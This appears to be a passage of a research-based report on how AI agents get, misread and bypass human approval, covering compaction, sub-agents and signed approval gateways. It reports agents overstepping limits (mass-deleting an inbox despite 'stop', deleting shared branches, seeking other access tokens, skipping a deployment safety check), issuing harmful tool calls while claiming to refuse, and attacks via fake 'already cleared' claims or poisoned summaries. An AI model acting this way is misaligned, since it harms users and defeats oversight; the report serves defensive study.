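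Some of the added sentences claimed that somebody, such as the legal department, had already cleared the request. Others presented the request as a small extension of something already approved. Both kinds raised the rate of harmful actions, shown here in per cent.

| Version of the request | With instructions to refuse harm | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.35 | 12.27 |
| Extension of an earlier approval | 3.14 | 15.02 |
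| Already cleared | 3.79 | 15.10 |

The increases are much smaller than those Hu found for automated approvers given unverified claims. One likely reason is that these requests were wrong whoever had agreed to them, whereas in Hu's main test the right answer depended on authorisation. Bonás and colleagues also tested whether each kind of pressure worked better in any of the four other languages than in English, and found no difference that survived correction for multiple comparisons. The estimates are too imprecise to show that claimed approvals work equally well in all five languages. A sentence asserting that Legal has agreed is quite unambiguous, so the result doesn't apply to ambiguous words such as *hai* or *achchha*.

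Language affected the overall rate of harmful actions. With instructions to refuse, models acted harmfully more often in Hindi and Portuguese than in English. Without those instructions, rates were higher in Hindi and Spanish. Llama-3.1-8B was an extreme case, with a rate of 1.23% in English and 40.22% in Hindi when instructed to refuse. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no tool calls for these requests in any of the five languages.

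This result does not necessarily contradict the web-page experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched a page for 21.3% of harmful requests in English and 77.4% in Igbo. In Chinese and Hindi, which both studies cover, its fetch rates were only 23.6% and 24.7%, so a model that performs well in five widely spoken languages could still be unreliable in Igbo. The two studies also used different requests, and a model may be more likely to fetch a page than to alter a personnel record.

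*Lumen-bench* mainly studies the gap between what a model writes and what it does. Models issued tool calls with substantive content in 16,822 trials, and in 8.57% of these a harmful call came with a refusal or an objection in the text. In one Portuguese trial, Qwen3-14B issued a payment to bribe an environmental inspector, then warned that bribery is prohibited. The rate was 3.19% in Spanish and 16.14% in Mandarin. The Mandarin figure is weak evidence about Mandarin in general because much of it comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which produced 218 of the 268 Mandarin cases under the instructions to refuse. The overall rate is also uncertain. Adjusting it with one researcher's labels for 83 Portuguese cases gave 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%.

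An agent's written reply is therefore poor evidence that it has waited for approval. An agent could write in fluent Hindi that it will not proceed without permission, yet issue the command in the same turn. An enforced approval step doesn't depend on what the agent writes, in any language.

### Localising the approval prompt

The application can also avoid interpreting the user's answer by offering buttons. If Maya presses one, the application receives a fixed value, such as "approve" or "refuse", attached to the deletion it showed her. The value stays the same whether the button is labelled in Japanese or Hindi, so nobody has to decide what *hai* meant. The application still has to store and enforce her answer.

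*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) translated a test of customer-service agents into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin. The agent saw translated options, and the software converted its choice back to the original English value before each tool call. Identifiers, status codes and tool names stayed untranslated.

*J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without that conversion. It compares a carefully localised Japanese version of the same kind of test with a machine-translated one. In 342 retail trials with the model GLM-5.2, an AI judge attributed 54 failures to the test software in the machine-translated version and 4 in the localised one. The main cause was that the tools' descriptions were in Japanese but the tools still accepted only English values. Customers' names caused further failures because the database held them in Latin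 letters and the conversation used Japanese script. An approval system could fail in the same way if its button returned the translated label, or if it tried to match an approved recipient by a transliterated name.

Keeping the tools, policies and database contents in English also seems to help agents complete tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, agents completed 62% of tasks when everything was in English and 61% when only the conversation was in another language. The rate fell to 51% when the rest was translated as well. The tests used GPT-5-mini, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-235B, and the drop may be smaller for newer models.

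A structured choice makes the approver's answer clear, but it doesn't ensure that they understood the question. If Maya presses "approve" under a question she only half understands, the application will still record a clear approval. The prompt therefore has to be in a language the approver reads well, which may differ from the one the agent's user writes in. When an engineer in Berlin starts a task and a database manager in Osaka decides on its deletions, the manager's language setting should determine the prompt's language.

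Translation errors in prompts are probably rare but can be serious. Native speakers reviewed 1,004 translated items for Nguyen and colleagues and found four errors that could change the correct action or its result. Before release, developers can have speakers of the language check fixed text, such as button labels and standard warnings, but not descriptions that a model translates while the agent is running. If the agent supplies that translation, the approver is again relying on the agent's account of its own action.

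It is safest to translate the fixed text in advance and insert the command, file name, recipient and amount unaltered. Yano and colleagues converted dollars into yen at a fixed rate to make their test conversations natural, but an approver needs to see the sum and currency that will leave the account.

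## When a real approval is applied too widely or too late

Maya's "Yes, delete old-exports" permits one deletion. It doesn't cover the folder next to `old-exports`, and it probably doesn't cover deleting `old-exports` next month, when a colleague may have put new files there. An agent that made either deletion would have a real approval from the right person, but for a different action.

The scope of an approval includes an action, a target, an amount, a period and a number of uses. Approval for a rent payment, for example, might cover one bank transfer of 900 euros to the landlord's account today. People rarely spell out all five, so an agent has to fill in the rest.

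### Requests that stop short of the action

The branch clean-up is one of several cases from its incident log that Anthropic uses to illustrate what Claude Code's automated approver should block.

| Request or situation | What the agent tried | What nobody had authorised |
|---|---|---|
| "Clean up old branches" | It listed the branches on the shared server, chose some by a pattern in their names and issued a deletion | The target (perhaps only local copies) and the amount (which branches count as old) |
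| "Cancel my job" | It searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name | The target, which could have been someone else's job |
| A login error partway through a task | It searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | The action: those tokens may have been meant for a different task |
| A deployment command that failed a safety check | It retried with an option that skips the check | The action: deploying doesn't include bypassing the check |
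| A script that needed debugging | It prepared to post the script to an outside website | The target: the user had named no outside recipient |

Anthropic instructs the automated approver to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This rule would make an agent useless if it applied to every step, since any task involves choices the user never mentioned. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without this check, because users can review the edits afterwards.

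If the agent had asked "Shall I delete these 14 branches from the shared server?" and listed them, a plain "yes" would have covered the action, the target and the number.

Recognising a dangerous action seems easier than recognising whether somebody has agreed to it. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that its automated approver had let through (17% of a small test set), the approver had usually identified the danger correctly, but had treated something the user really said as approval for an action it didn't cover. In one example, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent overwrote the shared history of the code.

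### One approval read as a standing permission

Some of those misses instead occurred because the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". A model applies an approval too widely by guessing what the user would want, and ordinary software can do the same by storing too few details with the approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects seventeen security advisories in which a product carried out an action that its approval did not authorise. The faults, all of which have fixes, were in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; Claude Code; and OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and connects to services such as email. Santos-Grueiro left out forged approvals and actions that ran with no approval at all, so every case involved a real approval from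 a person or a stored rule.

In twelve of the advisories, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. The product simply did something the approval had never covered. Several of these faults involved reusable approvals, such as those a user gives by choosing "Allow Always":

- An approval for one exact command also let the same program run with different arguments.
- An approval for a command in one directory also let it run in another.
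- An approval for a file transfer on one machine also applied to a different machine.

The developers fixed these faults by also recording the arguments, directory and machine that the user had approved. Other cases among the twelve had no reusable approval. In two of them, the approver had seen only part of the command. In another, the user had approved a specific version of a plugin, but the product installed a different one.

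According to Santos-Grueiro, a standing permission can still be sound if the system records its full scope and checks each new action against that record. This works for a narrow rule, such as one that lets an agent run a code formatter. A rule that permits any shell command covers almost everything, so the check blocks very little. Many users create such broad rules for convenience, according to Anthropic, and Claude Code suspends them when a user switches to automatic mode.

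Thirteen of the seventeen advisories concern OpenClaw, and the collection includes only faults that somebody found, fixed and published. The advisories are good evidence that these failures occur in real products, but they don't measure how often.

### Facts that change after approval

In the other five advisories, the approval was valid when the user gave it. Then somebody rewrote the approved script, edited the approved configuration entry, redirected a folder link or a program's search path, or tightened the policy while the action was queued. Each time, the product acted on the old approval.

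Agent frameworks can allow the same fault. Santos-Grueiro found that once a person has approved an action, LangChain's approval component runs it without rechecking the approval or the state of the data. The model isn't called between the approval and the action, so even a very careful model couldn't catch a change at that point.

An agent's own action can make an approval out of date. In one test, five models each grouped two edits to the same support ticket into a single request, and the approver accepted both for the ticket in its original state. Under the test's rules, the approval of the second edit was out of date once the first edit changed the ticket, but LangChain ran the second edit all five times.

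Santos-Grueiro's main study of behaviour tested whether models notice that an approval no longer holds while they can still respond. The same five models worked on eighteen tasks that involved making lasting changes to records on local services. Their instructions allowed them to change a record only while the approval and the conditions it was given under still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent then received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows the number of runs, out of 36 unless noted, in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change.

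| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

The denominators for Claude Fable 5 are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its runs as possible hacking.

The first column looks worse than it is because the agent had no way to find out about 22 of the 36 changes, yet any task it completed after one of them counted against it. Rereading the record would have revealed the other 14, so the models are partly to blame for those failures. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 8 of these 14 cases, and Gemma did so in 13.

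A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only if the model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol did so reliably. It checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. Most of Qwen's failures under the notice came from runs where it sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive.

A developer who checks only whether an agent completes its tasks won't see this problem. Santos-Grueiro also ran three customer-service tasks from a public benchmark and withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent changed the account. All the models except Qwen made the change in every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks.

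### Rechecking approval when the action takes effect

A notice can't help if the owner withdraws the approval just after the agent last checked. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that holds the data checks the approval as part of making the change. The change goes through only if the approval is still in force and covers the exact action, the facts it relied on are current, any earlier step it depends on has finished, and nobody has cancelled the task.

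One approval must meet all these conditions by itself. If J stands for an approval and c for a condition, the requirement is

∃J ∀c: J satisfies c.

A program that checks each condition separately can accept an action even when no single approval meets all the conditions. Suppose Maya approves deleting `old-exports` as it stands on Monday. On Tuesday a colleague adds files, and Maya's deputy approves deleting the enlarged folder but then withdraws his approval. Only Maya's approval is still in force, and only the deputy's matches the current contents. A program that looks separately for an approval in force and an approval that matches the contents will find both, even though nobody currently agrees to losing the new files.

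The check also has to happen in the same indivisible step as the change. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a program that rechecked approvals and then acted caught those already withdrawn, but missed those withdrawn between the check and the action.

In tests, a coding agent run on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed a bug and tried to publish the result to the live version after the owner had silently withdrawn permission to do so. A service that checked only the state of the code accepted all twelve attempts. With the full check, it accepted none, and in eleven of the twelve runs the agent then published to a test version for which it had separate permission. The release instructions had named that alternative, so an agent that wasn't told about it might recover less well.

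Computing time is a small part of the burden. When one service held the approvals and another held the data, the whole exchange took roughly 47 to 57 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's software added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that enforced the same checks.

The larger drawback is that some approved work is refused. When sixteen processes held approvals for the same version of one record, only one could use its approval, because its change made the other fifteen approvals out of date. A policy can also be stricter than necessary. In the LangChain tests, the policy tied each approval to the entire ticket, so a change to a field the agent hadn't read caused refusals in every model's runs.

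Withdrawing an approval can also take effect late when approvals and data sit in separate services. The approval service issues a single-use reservation that expires after a set time. If Maya withdraws her approval after the reservation is issued, the reservation remains usable until it expires. A shorter expiry time narrows this gap, but more legitimate actions then run out of time.

Commit-time authorisation covers only the facts that a developer thought to list and the actions that pass through the checking service. It can't make a vague approval precise. If a company's policy treats "clean up old branches" as permission to delete any branch, the service will enforce that policy. A developer who connects an agent to somebody else's email service usually can't add a check inside that service.

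### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

An approval rule can also disappear while the agent is working. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the application replaces the earlier part with a summary, usually written by the model. This is called context compaction.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, reported that an OpenClaw agent had begun deleting emails in bulk without her approval. She had asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Screenshots show that it continued after she wrote "Do not do that" and "Stop don't do anything". She stopped it by running to the computer and killing the processes. Fortune (2026) reported that she had used the same arrangement on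 a test inbox for weeks. By Yue's account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

The screenshots are good evidence that the agent deleted emails, but it is unclear how many. Fortune wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces a message in which the agent mentions hundreds of emails.

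The explanation is less certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find, and that she told another user she might have missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. That reply is poor evidence against compaction as the cause, because her question had just restated the rule. But a lost rule doesn't explain why the agent kept going despite new messages telling it to stop.

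Yue's rule existed only in the conversation. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that OpenClaw also keeps a memory file, which survives compaction. The agent wrote her rule into that file after the damage. Writing it there earlier would have kept the rule available to the agent, though the agent would still have had to follow it.

### What summaries leave out

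In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. An agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reviewed an inbox under nearly the same rule. After compaction, it received a scripted message, such as "continue", that told it to go on but did not approve any deletion. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

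The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. Of those 25, 2 ended in deletions, compared with 28 of the 75 in which the summary dropped the rule. The sessions came from 20 random starting points with five continuation messages each, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials, but the difference is large.

When the researchers restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. The summary had often recast the job as deleting unwanted email, which may explain why the rule alone was no longer enough to stop the agent every time.

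Other studies found the same pattern with different rules. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models in 1,323 runs. Violations rose from 0% to 30% after compaction, and every violation occurred where the summary had left out the rule. Rules particular to an organisation, such as "Ask Maya before deleting a folder", were affected far more than general safety norms, which models have usually learned in training. Chen also found that an attacker can influence which rules a summary leaves out.

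Stronger models lose rules too. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on rebuilding a program from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

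Salle and colleagues' explanation is that the agent can reread the half-finished program on the disk but can't recover the rule, which was only ever in the conversation. For the two models with the largest context windows, how early compaction began made no measurable difference to task scores, so an agent can lose its approval rule and still appear competent.

The obvious fix is to store rules apart from the summary and add them back each time. Wang and colleagues added a separate step to extract the user's constraints from the conversation. It kept over 90% of them, while the ordinary summarisers in their main tests kept 17% on average. Agents then chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice questions, an easier test than leaving a real inbox alone. An extractor that misses one constraint in ten isn't reliable enough for a rule that protects a production database. Chen instead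 copied the rules unchanged into the shortened conversation. This added about 47 tokens (short pieces of text) and brought violations back to 0%, though Chen reports that this method also fails in some cases.

### When a summary takes the user's place

A summary can also attribute someone else's words to the user. In their study of authorisation across compaction, Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every case, the application inserted the summary as a message from the user.

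Compaction can widen an agent's permissions when a program works them out from what the user asked for. Progent, the program used in the main experiments, reads the latest user message, writes a list of permitted actions and enforces it. After compaction, the latest user message may be the summary, which includes text from web pages, emails and documents. To separate the effect of the summary's position from that of its content, Fei and colleagues placed the same summaries in the conversation either as a user message or as tool output. The summary widened the permissions in 21 of 30 cases when it was a user message, but left them unchanged in 28 of 30 when it was tool output.

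Their clearest test used a rent payment. The user gave the landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from an attacker and contained a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. The researchers compared the permissions derived from each of 320 summaries, written by two recent models, with those derived from the user's own words.

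Permissions derived from the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-5.5. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it. The summariser had recorded both account numbers, as a good summary should, but the program that read the summary could no longer identify which one the user had given.

Fixing the permissions once, at the user's first request, would prevent the summary from influencing them, but agents would then often fail to complete the user's later requests. Agents finished a second task in 7 of 60 sessions with fixed permissions, compared with 41 of 60 when Progent derived new permissions for each request.

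Fei and colleagues instead give the summary only to the agent. The permission program receives only the user's messages, which the software authenticates with a cryptographic code and carries over word for word. Before using the messages, the software checks that they are all present, genuine, and in their original order. Checking that none are missing prevents a "yes" from surviving without the "no, wait" that followed it. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions.

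The researchers tested this remedy in 40 sessions that contained an attack.

| Source of permissions | What the agent reads | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary, as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| User's own messages | Summary, as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| User's own messages | Summary, as tool output | 0 | 19 |
| User's own messages | User's own messages | 1 | 26 |
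| User's request, no compaction | Full conversation | 2 | 27 |

The one attack in the fourth row also succeeded without compaction. The agent was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so current agents would probably complete more of the tasks.

The checks take less than half a millisecond, but the software has to keep its keys and message counts where the agent can't reach them. Fei and colleagues tested the remedy on replayed sessions and haven't built it into a commercial product. In 5 or 6 of the 40 sessions where the agent read the summary, the permissions still allowed the attacker's payment or message because the user hadn't named a recipient. The text-only limit also still applies to any detail the user leaves to a document.

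The meaning of a short reply depends on the question before it, so the application would also have to store the agent's question with Maya's "yes", in a form the agent can't alter.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Since October 2026, the automated approver in Codex has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words. In a test with falsified summaries, the earlier version approved 5 of 33 harmful actions and the later version approved none.

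### Instructions passed to sub-agents

An agent with a large job often acts as an orchestrator and divides the work among sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own conversation, which opens with the orchestrator's instruction where the user's message would normally be. Fei and colleagues describe 78 sub-agent records from Claude Code that begin this way.

Suppose Maya asks for more disk space and repeats that the agent must ask before it deletes anything. The orchestrator decides that `old-exports` is unused and tells a sub-agent to remove it. The sub-agent receives a clear command to delete a named folder, but its conversation doesn't include her rule, so even a sub-agent that interprets permission perfectly would go ahead. If it did ask its "user", the orchestrator might answer instead of Maya.

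Anthropic's automated approver therefore checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wrote. Once the sub-agent has started, the approver may lack the context to distinguish the orchestrator's instruction from the user's. Before the sub-agent returns its results, a further check covers everything it did, in case something it read has diverted it. If this check finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results. The warning can limit further harm, but it can't undo what the sub-agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

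Fei and colleagues argue that their remedy would extend to sub-agents because it authenticates the user's words when they arrive, not at compaction. However, they list multi-agent work among the settings still to be tested. In Maya's case, the permission program would read her actual messages when the sub-agent tried to delete the folder, and find a request for disk space and a rule about asking. A check by the service that stores the folder would also work, because it would look for Maya's approval whichever agent sent the command.

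## Recording and enforcing approval outside the agent

If a service checks for Maya's approval before it deletes a folder, the agent must be unable to write that approval itself, and the approval must name the deletion. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) turns these requirements into a criterion, under which an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent still can't produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

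The criterion comes from two-factor logins, which ask for a password and a second proof, such as a code from a phone. The code helps because someone who steals the password doesn't automatically get the phone. If the user types both into the same fake login page, the thief gets both and the code adds no protection. A "yes" typed into the agent's chat has the same weakness, because a compromised agent controls the chat. Kodathala and colleagues cite a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which testers tried to manipulate agents. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, and that person wasn't the agent's owner.

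*Approve What, Exactly?* is a preprint that evaluates a defence its authors built, called Agent Step-Up (ASU). They don't claim to have invented its parts, since several earlier designs already tie an approval to an exact action. The approvers in their experiments were simulations or language models, so the results don't show how well people review.

### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues divide the criterion into seven properties. They assume that a compromised agent can read or alter everything within its reach, including its memory and tools, the chat, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there.

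1. **Agent independence.** Nothing within the agent's reach lets it read, forge, answer or reuse an approval. A security key stored on the agent's own computer fails this test.
2. **Binding.** The approver's signature covers the action that runs, in every detail.
3. **Single use and expiry.** An approval allows at most one execution and lapses after a set time.
4. **Trusted display.** Trusted software builds the prompt from the action itself and labels any explanation from the agent as unverified.
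5. **A verifiable record.** An outsider can check that the approver's device signed this action.
6. **Limited standing permissions.** If the approver also allows similar actions, each later action must match every detail except those the approver expressly left open.
7. **Flood resistance.** The agent can't obtain a "yes" by sending request after request.

A mechanism can have only some of these properties. For example, a six-digit code from an authenticator app comes from outside the chat but contains no information about the payment, so the same code could release a different one. Even with all seven properties, a person can still approve a harmful action that the prompt describes correctly.

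### A rent payment, step by step

Suppose Maya asks her agent to pay the October rent of 900 euros. ASU places a program called a gateway between the agent and the bank. The gateway runs on a separate computer and holds the payment credentials, while the agent holds only a token that lets it send requests.

When the agent requests the payment, the gateway first normalises the request by rewriting it in a standard form. For example, it makes file paths absolute and email addresses lower case, so that two spellings of the same action become identical. It also rejects any argument it doesn't recognise and accepts at most one amount and one currency per request. *Faramesh* (2026), another proposal for controlling agents from outside, also requires equivalent actions to take the same form, whichever framework produced them.

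From the normalised request D, the gateway computes a digest, a short value that serves as a fingerprint:

h = SHA-256(D).

SHA-256 is a standard function that always produces the same 256-bit digest for the same input. Changing 900 to 901 produces an unrelated digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest. The gateway then checks its policy, which can allow the request, deny it or require approval. If the payment needs approval, the gateway stores D and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending request.

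Maya opens the approval page on her phone. The gateway sends the page there directly and never through the agent. The page shows the payment, and if she accepts it, her phone signs with a passkey. A passkey is a pair of linked keys: her device keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and the gateway has the public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The phone signs a value that combines five items:

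c = SHA-256(tag, h, id, n, g).

The tag names the version of the protocol, h is the digest of the payment and id is the identifier of the approval. The nonce, n, is a value that the gateway uses only once, so Maya's signature on the September rent won't be valid for the October request. The last item, g, is the digest of a standing permission and is empty unless Maya also chose to allow similar payments.

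The agent can now send the identifier back to the gateway. The gateway marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests can't both succeed. It then executes the payment it stored. The table shows what happens if an attacker takes over the agent after Maya approves 900 euros.

| What the agent sends | What the gateway does |
|---|---|
| The identifier alone | Pays the stored 900 euros |
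| The identifier with a request for 9,000 euros | Computes a different digest, refuses and pays nothing |
| The same identifier after the payment | Refuses, because the approval has been used |
| The identifier after the approval expires | Refuses |

The higher payment fails because Maya's signature covers h, and the request for 9,000 euros has a different digest, h′. The agent would have to ask for a new approval, and Maya would see the new amount on her phone. The gateway does not need to check whether 9,000 euros is a suspicious rent. Because the signature covers the digest of the action shown on Maya's screen, it also solves the problem of a short "yes" whose question is lost during compaction.

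Kodathala and colleagues tested four kinds of misuse that occur after a person approves something. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered only a session, and none succeeded against ASU. The design should achieve this, because binding removes the opportunity for an attack instead of making one harder. It also adds little computing time. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a request that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a signature, excluding network delays and Maya's own time.

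A standing permission needs the same signature. If Maya ticks "allow similar", the gateway builds the permission from the payment she just approved. In later payments, the account must stay the same, but the amount can vary up to a cap and the free text up to a maximum length. The permission also has an expiry time, a maximum number of uses and a limit on the total amount, and it works for only one tool in one session. The faulty "Allow Always" settings in the published security advisories recorded much less.

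The digest covers only the request. It doesn't replace rechecking the facts behind an approval when the action takes effect, or authenticating the invoice that supplied an account number. The gateway also has no effect on actions that bypass it, so if the agent also has Maya's banking password, it can pay without going through the gateway.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

Before AI agents could make payments, banks in Europe had to bind a customer's approval to a particular payment, which the EU's 2018 rules call dynamic linking. Under the chapter *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payment provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and the code the provider accepts must correspond to the amount the payer originally agreed to. If the amount or the payee changes, the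 code becomes invalid. According to the regulation's text on EUR-Lex, remote electronic payments need this additional protection because they carry a higher risk of fraud.

The amount and payee are most of what matters in a bank transfer, but some agent actions have many more details. If approval for an email covered only the main recipient, the agent could still copy in someone else or change the attachment, so ASU's digest covers every argument.

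### Microsoft's toolkit and the Agent Payments Protocol

Microsoft's documents show an approval workflow without this kind of binding. Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software for enforcing policies on agents, with approval workflows that can require several people to agree. In Microsoft's tutorial for the toolkit, *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Workflows*, a policy pauses every money transfer and sends a message to an outside service such as Slack. The sample message contains the name of the rule, the type of action ("transfer"), the list of approvers and the time, but not the amount or the payee. The reply contains a yes or no, the approver's name and a reason, but nothing that identifies the particular transfer.

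An employee who saw only that message wouldn't know whether the agent was about to send $5 or $5 million. Asking a second employee wouldn't help, since both would get the same message. The toolkit has the missing information, since another example in the tutorial reads the amount and automatically approves transfers under $1,000 during business hours. A developer could add the amount and payee to the message, but the approval would still need to apply only to that amount and payee.

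The tutorial is stronger on handling failures. The toolkit refuses the action if the developer hasn't set up a way to approve it, if the approval program crashes, or if nobody answers in time (five minutes by default). Engineers call this failing closed. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, an index of the toolkit's main design choices, also lists it as the accepted rule for errors in policy checks.

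In June 2026, Microsoft accepted a stricter design, Architecture Decision Record 0030. Kodathala and colleagues ran the code and report that the digest covers the whole action, each approval works once, and a language model's output can't count as human approval. The toolkit refused when they changed an action after approval, and they consider it the strongest outside design they tested. They also found a flaw in the normalisation. The toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own format, so a checking program written in another language would produce a different digest for three of five sample numbers. The mismatch would block legitimate actions but wouldn't let a changed one through.

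The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, applies the same principle to shopping. Under its specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs a checkout, which records what the user is buying and on what terms. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", an interface that shows the purchase to the user and obtains a signature. The specification requires this interface to run on deterministic code, with no language model. The user signs one authorisation for the merchant and another for the companies that handle the payment, and both contain a digest of the merchant's checkout. If the agent presents the authorisations with a different checkout, the digests won't match and the merchant must reject the purchase.

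AP2 lets outsiders check more than Microsoft's design does. The merchant and the payment companies can each verify the user's authorisation and use it as evidence in a dispute. According to Kodathala and colleagues' comparison, the approver in Microsoft's design doesn't sign the action, so an outsider has to trust the toolkit's own records.

This protection is weaker in AP2's autonomous mode, which is meant for purchases made while the user is away. The user signs a set of limits, and the agent later signs the exact purchase with its own key, so a compromised agent could choose any purchase within the limits. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish. It also forbids shopping agents from presenting another authorisation of this kind until they receive a rejection of the previous one, but a compromised agent could ignore this rule. Kodathala and colleagues found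 that a total budget holds across several purchases only if the developer's software tracks what the agent has already spent.

AP2 is still changing. Its developers say that AP2 will continue towards standardisation in working groups at FIDO, the industry alliance behind passkeys.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Most developers use the approval protocol in their agent runtime, the library that runs the loop around the model, instead of writing their own. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, nine by running test programs with a dummy model and the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. One of the nine, smolagents, has no built-in approval step. The researchers could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms, of which three passed, one passed partly and four failed.

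| Approval mechanism | Binding | Single use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Partial |
| AutoGen (approval of code) | Pass | Pass |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | Partial | Partial |
| LangGraph | Fail | Partial |
| Agno | Fail | Partial |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | Partial |
| CrewAI (check before a tool call) | Fail, low severity | Pass |

A mechanism failed on binding if another part of the system could change the action after approval through a documented interface. Google ADK resisted this, but it did not resist changes to its stored session data. A mechanism was rated "partial" on single use if an approval worked only once in normal operation but could work again when someone resumed from an earlier saved state, which could send an approved payment twice.

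None of the seven mechanisms tested for flooding limited the number of pending requests within a run. The researchers concluded from the code and documentation that none of the runtimes produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify. The runtimes store the answer as an unsigned value, such as true or false.

The runtimes also fail on agent independence, but this result is assumed rather than measured. Their approval functions run in the same process as the agent, and the researchers assume that an attacker who controls the agent also controls that process. This standard is demanding because a malicious web page that diverts the model doesn't automatically give the attacker control of the surrounding program, so an ordinary enforced pause still helps. The assumption is more realistic for an agent that can run any shell command on the computer that hosts its approval software.

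The audit covers each runtime's default behavior. A team can close several of the gaps by storing each approval with a nonce and letting only a trusted service resume a paused run. Upgrading may not fix them. An earlier paper reported Agno's binding fault in versions up to 3.0.9, and the researchers reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. They did not test Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor.

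### Recording who approved what

An approval step also needs a reliable record, and software can fail to keep one even when the approval itself works. *Fail-closed approval audit and turn binding* (2026), a design record from an open-source project for the TYPO3 website system, describes such a fault. If the software failed to save a person's approval, it logged a warning and ran the action anyway, so an agent could carry out a destructive action with no record of who had approved it. The project also found that only one of its interfaces used a digest to check that the approver had reviewed the current version of the request.

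The first fault comes from recording the approval after the action runs. If the software must save the approval before it can run the action, a full disk or a broken database stops the action.

ASU protects its log by linking each entry to the one before it with a digest, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. The links also depend on a secret key, so someone without the key can't rebuild the whole chain. An auditor can check Maya's signature on an individual approval offline, without the log, using her public key and the gateway's web identity.

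*EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and not an adopted standard, reviews several existing kinds of digital token. Some identify the software that made a request and others verify the machine it ran on, but none of them shows that a named person authorised the action. Maya's signature comes closer to showing this, but it proves only that her device signed the payment, not that she read it.

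### What the formal proof assumes

Kodathala and colleagues checked ASU with Tamarin, a program that takes a mathematical model of a security protocol and searches for a proof or an attack. In their model, the agent is the attacker. It chooses every request and every word of explanation, sees all of the gateway's replies, and can open any number of sessions. They tested 53 statements about ASU and six weaker designs, including some they expected to be false, and Tamarin gave the expected result for all of them.

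The main guarantees depend on up to three assumptions:

- Maya decides from the trusted details on her screen and ignores the agent's explanation.
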